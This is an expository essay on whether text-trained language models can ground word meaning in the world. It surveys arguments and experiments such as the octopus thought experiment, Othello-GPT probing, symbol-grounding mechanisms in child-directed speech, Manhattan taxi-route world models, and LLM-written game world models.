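A language model trained only on text lacks even the images that a model trained on a child's recordings receives. It sees the word "ball" only among other words, never with a picture of a ball. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a vector and learns to predict the next token. But the people who wrote the text had seen and handled balls, and had learned the word from other people. Researchers disagree about whether a model can acquire concepts of things from their writing.

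### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. When she writes about coconuts, it sends a suitable reply, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

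Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made a similar case in *Experience Grounds Language* by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text may reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll. Someone who has handled all three also knows that an orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture, while an orange and a banana can both be peeled and eaten. Bisk and colleagues added that writers leave out whatever they assume everyone has seen, and concluded that learning language requires perception, action and social contact as well as text.

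Language models have since done better than some of these arguments predicted. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail to answer convincingly if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models often give plausible answers to such questions. Plausible answers still don't show whether "coconut" means anything to the system itself, which was the original question.

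### A society's world model

Taniguchi and colleagues ask how a language model without senses can give such good answers. They distinguish a personal world model, which an agent builds through its own sensing and acting, from an objective description of things and their relations. A language model has no body to build a personal world model with, and it's hard to see how it could get an objective description without access to the world.

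According to the collective world model hypothesis, people build personal models of the world by handling things, and they adjust their words to one another as they talk. The theory of collective predictive coding describes this process mathematically. The resulting language encodes much of what people's separate models contain, and a language model recovers an approximation of that content from text. For example, people who have dropped cups write about cups smashing, so a language model can learn that cups are fragile without dropping one. What it learns looks objective but is a combination of many people's points of view.

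The hypothesis explains how a language model could know so much, but only where writers have recorded enough. Few people bother to write that a saucer stays behind when someone lifts the cup. The hypothesis also makes other people essential to the model, but only as the source of its data. The model learns from their interaction without taking part, as does a model trained on films of hands lifting cups.

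Floridi and colleagues agree that models depend on human experience, but conclude that they circumvent the grounding problem and don't solve it. They compare two ways of answering a question. Let h be a person's situation, meaning what the person knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable writing in that situation. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the person reads in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

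P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and any claim that falls outside P_human(h) is a hallucination.

This makes ambiguous questions risky. Suppose two people type "Can I heat this glass?", one about a jam jar and the other about a laboratory beaker. The model receives the same words from both, so an answer is safe only if it is correct for both objects. The most useful answer left might be "some glass cracks when heated".

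The definition also measures the model against human writing rather than the world. If every reliable source makes the same false claim about glass, a model that repeats it isn't hallucinating. In this framework only people experience the world directly, so only they could discover the mistake. This matters for the correction test because the model could fix such an error only after someone else had found it.

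### Uranium at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's words can refer to things even though the model depends on people in this way. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it, because the word reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who had. A language model is another link in that chain. Word order also reflects the order of things to some extent, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened.

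A chain like this lets internal states carry information about the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière also have to explain how those states can be wrong. They appeal to function, arguing that a state is wrong when it fails to track what training preserved it to track. The difficulty is that predicting the next token seems to be a task about words alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. "The cup fell on the tiles" and "she knocked her mug off the table" lead to similar continuations, as do thousands of other sentences. A model needs fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to represent what happened and predict from that than to memorise the sentences. Training may therefore favour internal states that track the situation, though Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains. They also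 argue that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. CLIP receives pictures, but it is trained only to match them with captions, and they doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking things in the world.

On their account, what a model's states mean depends on the model's history. Suppose someone fills an untrained model with random parameters that happen to be identical to those of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would mean nothing, although a little further training would begin to change that. The two models would give the same answers to every question, so none of the four tests could tell them apart. Denying meaning to only one of them conflicts with Ludwig's view that we judge which concepts someone has by what she can do. An ordinary copy of a trained model is less puzzling, because its parameter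 values still result from the original's training.

### Does a rating count as a correction?

Coelho Mollo and Millière base a second argument on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict these preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the separate model and trains the language model to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so.

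Suppose the judges rank answers only by accuracy, and so prefer "a cup will probably break on a stone floor" to "a cup will probably bounce off a stone floor". Training then keeps the internal states that help the model answer accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that those states acquire the function of tracking facts about cups and floors. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before this training, so such a marginal procedure could hardly be what gives them meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system's answers are and whether they mean anything are separate questions.

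That reply seems right to me, but the argument has a bigger problem because judges can only reward what they believe or like. A state that tracks what judges will accept does as well in training as one that tracks the truth, and better wherever the judges are wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid it in their example by assuming that the judges care only about accuracy.

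Human feedback passes the correction test in a minimal sense, because somebody finds a mistake and training changes the model. But it is far from what Davidson meant by triangulation. The judge responds to a sentence, not to a cup that the judge and the model can both see, and the model can't check the judge's verdict against its own observations. In the naming game with handwritten digits, communication improved the agents' categories only when the listener could reject a name that didn't fit what it saw. Preference training, by contrast, changes the model whether or not the judge is right. Arguing with the finished model is closer to a conversation, but it normally doesn't change the model's parameters.

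### Learning words in conversation

Other researchers think a system should learn words by talking with people. Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, argue that a model of word meaning must connect with the physical world and learn through interactive dialogue. They object that most systems combining text and images learn their initial vector for "red" from text alone, so that vector contains nothing about how red looks.

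In one method, each word has its own small classifier, which uses an object's features to estimate the probability that the word fits it. Objects that people have described with the word serve as positive examples, and other objects as negative ones. To interpret a phrase, the system multiplies the probabilities for its words. If a cup scores 0.9 for "white" and 0.8 for "cup", its score for "white cup" is 0.72. A white saucer that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.09, so the system picks the cup. A robot that used this method in conversation often learned a word from a single use of it and several camera frames of the object.

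So dialogue can be an efficient way to learn words, but the robot's success doesn't show that dialogue is necessary. The classifiers need only objects and descriptions, and Kennington and Schlangen report that the method also works with an existing collection of described photographs. The method can also fail the separation test. When someone says "the white cup", the same object becomes a positive example for both "white" and "cup", so if all the white things in the training data are cups, the two classifiers may learn much the same thing. A partner could hand the robot a white saucer to help separate the two words, but a well-chosen set of photographs could include one too.

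### When a pattern matches the world

Another reply to the octopus argument is that patterns inside language models match patterns in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes several examples. In one study, models represented colour words in a way that partly matched how similar the colours look to people. In another, part of a model's activity followed the dates of events mentioned in a prompt, with intermediate values for events that fell between two others. Like the partial agreement between vision and language networks, these matches raise the question of what the shared pattern is about.

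Williams argues that a matching pattern is not enough, because such matches are everywhere, as Newman's objection showed. The system also has to use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short path. If so, a rat whose connections matched the maze poorly would be more likely to get lost.

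If people write about similar colours in similar phrases, a language model could match the colours just by matching the phrases, without representing colours at all. Williams takes seriously the possibility that these models represent things beyond text, but a match alone can't establish that they do. Researchers also have to find out how the model uses the match.

### Flipping a tile in Othello

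The best-known test of this used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board and flipping each other's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

Researchers looked for a representation of the board by probing the network. They recorded its internal activity partway through many games and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from this activity. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activity contains that information. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works when it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

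A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether changing the information changed the network's predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that they altered the network's activity so that one tile changed from "yours" to "mine", and its predictions changed to fit the altered board. The requirement is that a system use its internal pattern, and this result meets it better than the colour results do. The network also clearly passes the part of the intervention test that concerns changes inside a network. Since the researchers could change one tile in the representation, the result suggests that the network represents squares somewhat separately.

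But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the rules and the list of moves completely determine the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves caution that ordinary text has few strict rules like these. The network's errors are also easy to identify, because anyone can replay the moves on a real board. A conversation about cups doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the kitchen and check for errors in the same way.

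### A book in the notes and a book in speech

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the place inside a model where a spoken word becomes tied to a description of its surroundings. They used CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children, in which transcribers had added notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. Wu and colleagues gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model started with no link between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

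After training small models from scratch, they tested them on 100 nouns. In one example, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and then the child says "I love this". The question is whether the spoken word "book" is now more probable than it would be after a note about a toy. They call their measure grounding information gain:

G(v) = average of log [ P(v in speech | note mentions v) / P(v in speech | note mentions u) ],

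where v is the noun being tested. The average covers ten contexts and each of the 99 other nouns u. If the model gives "book" a probability of 2 per cent after the note about a book and 0.2 per cent after the one about a toy, the ratio is 10 and the gain for this pair is 2.3, using natural logarithms.

The gain rose steadily as transformers trained. Early on, it was larger for words whose two tokens had often occurred near each other in the training data. Later, this relationship weakened while the gain kept rising, so simple co-occurrence doesn't fully explain what the models learned. LSTMs, an older kind of network, showed little gain.

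In a transformer with 12 layers, the connection depended mainly on a few attention heads in the middle layers, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads carried information from the noun in the note to the point just before the spoken noun. When Wu and colleagues switched them off, the model's surprisal at the correct word (−log P) rose from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithms are natural, the word's typical probability fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the surprisal at 4.76.

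This is good causal evidence about how the model connects the two tokens, but both tokens are words. A transcriber had already seen the book and called it a book, so the model has only linked two vocabularies, as a reader of Harnad's dictionary might. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can be seen as a study of how symbols become connected to each other.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs instead of notes, using DINOv2, a vision network trained without text, to turn the photographs into features. For the mismatched version of each picture, they used an image generator to replace the region containing the object. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern, and switching off the corresponding heads again did more damage than switching off random ones. Because the rest of the picture stayed the same, the experiment partly passes the separation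 test. It doesn't test whether the model can re-identify a particular book, predict what happens when someone moves it, or detect its own mistakes. It also links the word only to an image, so it can't show whether the word stands for books or for pictures of them.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

A model can make excellent predictions from a very poor map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions between pairs of points in Manhattan, based on real taxi rides. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns, such as "east, north". Depending on the version, the directions followed the shortest route, a route that was shortest after random changes to the street lengths, or a random walk.

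All three networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity. But Vafa and colleagues show that predicting legal moves can require very little knowledge. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. Telling two boards apart requires looking at longer sequences of moves that only one of them allows.

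They turned this idea into two tests. The *compression* test checks whether a network accepts the same onward routes after two different journeys that have reached the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. The *distinction* test checks whether it finds the onward routes that are possible from one intersection but not from another. They also added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

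| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

These measures correspond fairly closely to three of the tests for a reliable concept. Compression is like re-identification, because the network has to treat a corner as the same place whichever route led there. Distinction resembles separation, and detours are interventions. The networks trained on shortest routes fail all three. The one trained on random walks does much better, although a map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes still contained streets running in impossible directions. When they added errors to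 correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the impossible streets. But the compression test is strict, because a pair of journeys scores zero if the network accepts even one onward route after one journey but not the other. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 may therefore understate its reliability.

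The difference between the networks comes from their data. A driver on the shortest route never takes a wrong turn, so a network trained on such routes has no examples of recovering from one, just as the learner in the saucer example never sees a saucer alone. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games did well on compression and distinction, but one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves. People usually write for a purpose, so the ordinary text that language models learn from probably has more in common with championship games than with random ones.

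Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. The eight models tested, all now old, scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

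### World models that run but don't match

Newer language models can write a world model as a program or a structured file, which lets researchers check every state and rule. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write world models of nine simple games. Each file had to specify the players, states, actions, probabilities and observations. Every model tried every game three times, which produced 135 files.

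All but one of the files passed a strict check for whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of these 134 exactly matched the reference versions the researchers had written. To measure partial matches, Djaffal and colleagues paired corresponding players, states and actions even when their names differed, then compared everything that could happen within three steps. Each file's score combined the share of the reference that it reproduced with the share of its own content that the reference supported. The mean score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match.

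The most common fault was extra structure. For a bidding game with two levels of bid, Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four levels and 101 states, although the instructions ruled out invented bids. A planning program using that version would work out its strategy for the wrong game. In more open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources, most of the models tended to leave things out instead.

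A file can score low and still be a good model of the game. One file might represent a cup's position and contents as a single state and another as two, and the measure penalises such differences even when both are reasonable. Scores also varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some games have several sensible descriptions. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what they can do. And a file that a model writes on request may not record the internal states it uses to answer other questions.

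The results of the repeated attempts are harder to explain away. With identical instructions and settings meant to minimise random variation, a model matched the reference all three times in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game. A system with a stable concept of a game should tend to settle on one description, even if several are reasonable. This counts against the models on something like the re-identification test, though it is weaker evidence than a failure to recognise the same state within a single description.

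Djaffal and colleagues also gave the models socially delicate scenarios with and without a country's name. Naming the country changed the structure of the world that most models wrote. The models may be mixing facts about a situation with associations from their training text, which would be a failure of separation. But each model wrote only one version per condition, with settings that allow random variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

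The files also show that correction depends on something detecting the error. On the first attempt, 124 of the 135 passed a basic validity check. The researchers returned the failures for repair, and the models eventually fixed all of them. They could do this because a program had found the errors. That program could not detect an invented bid in a file that ran without errors, so nothing prompted the model to remove it.
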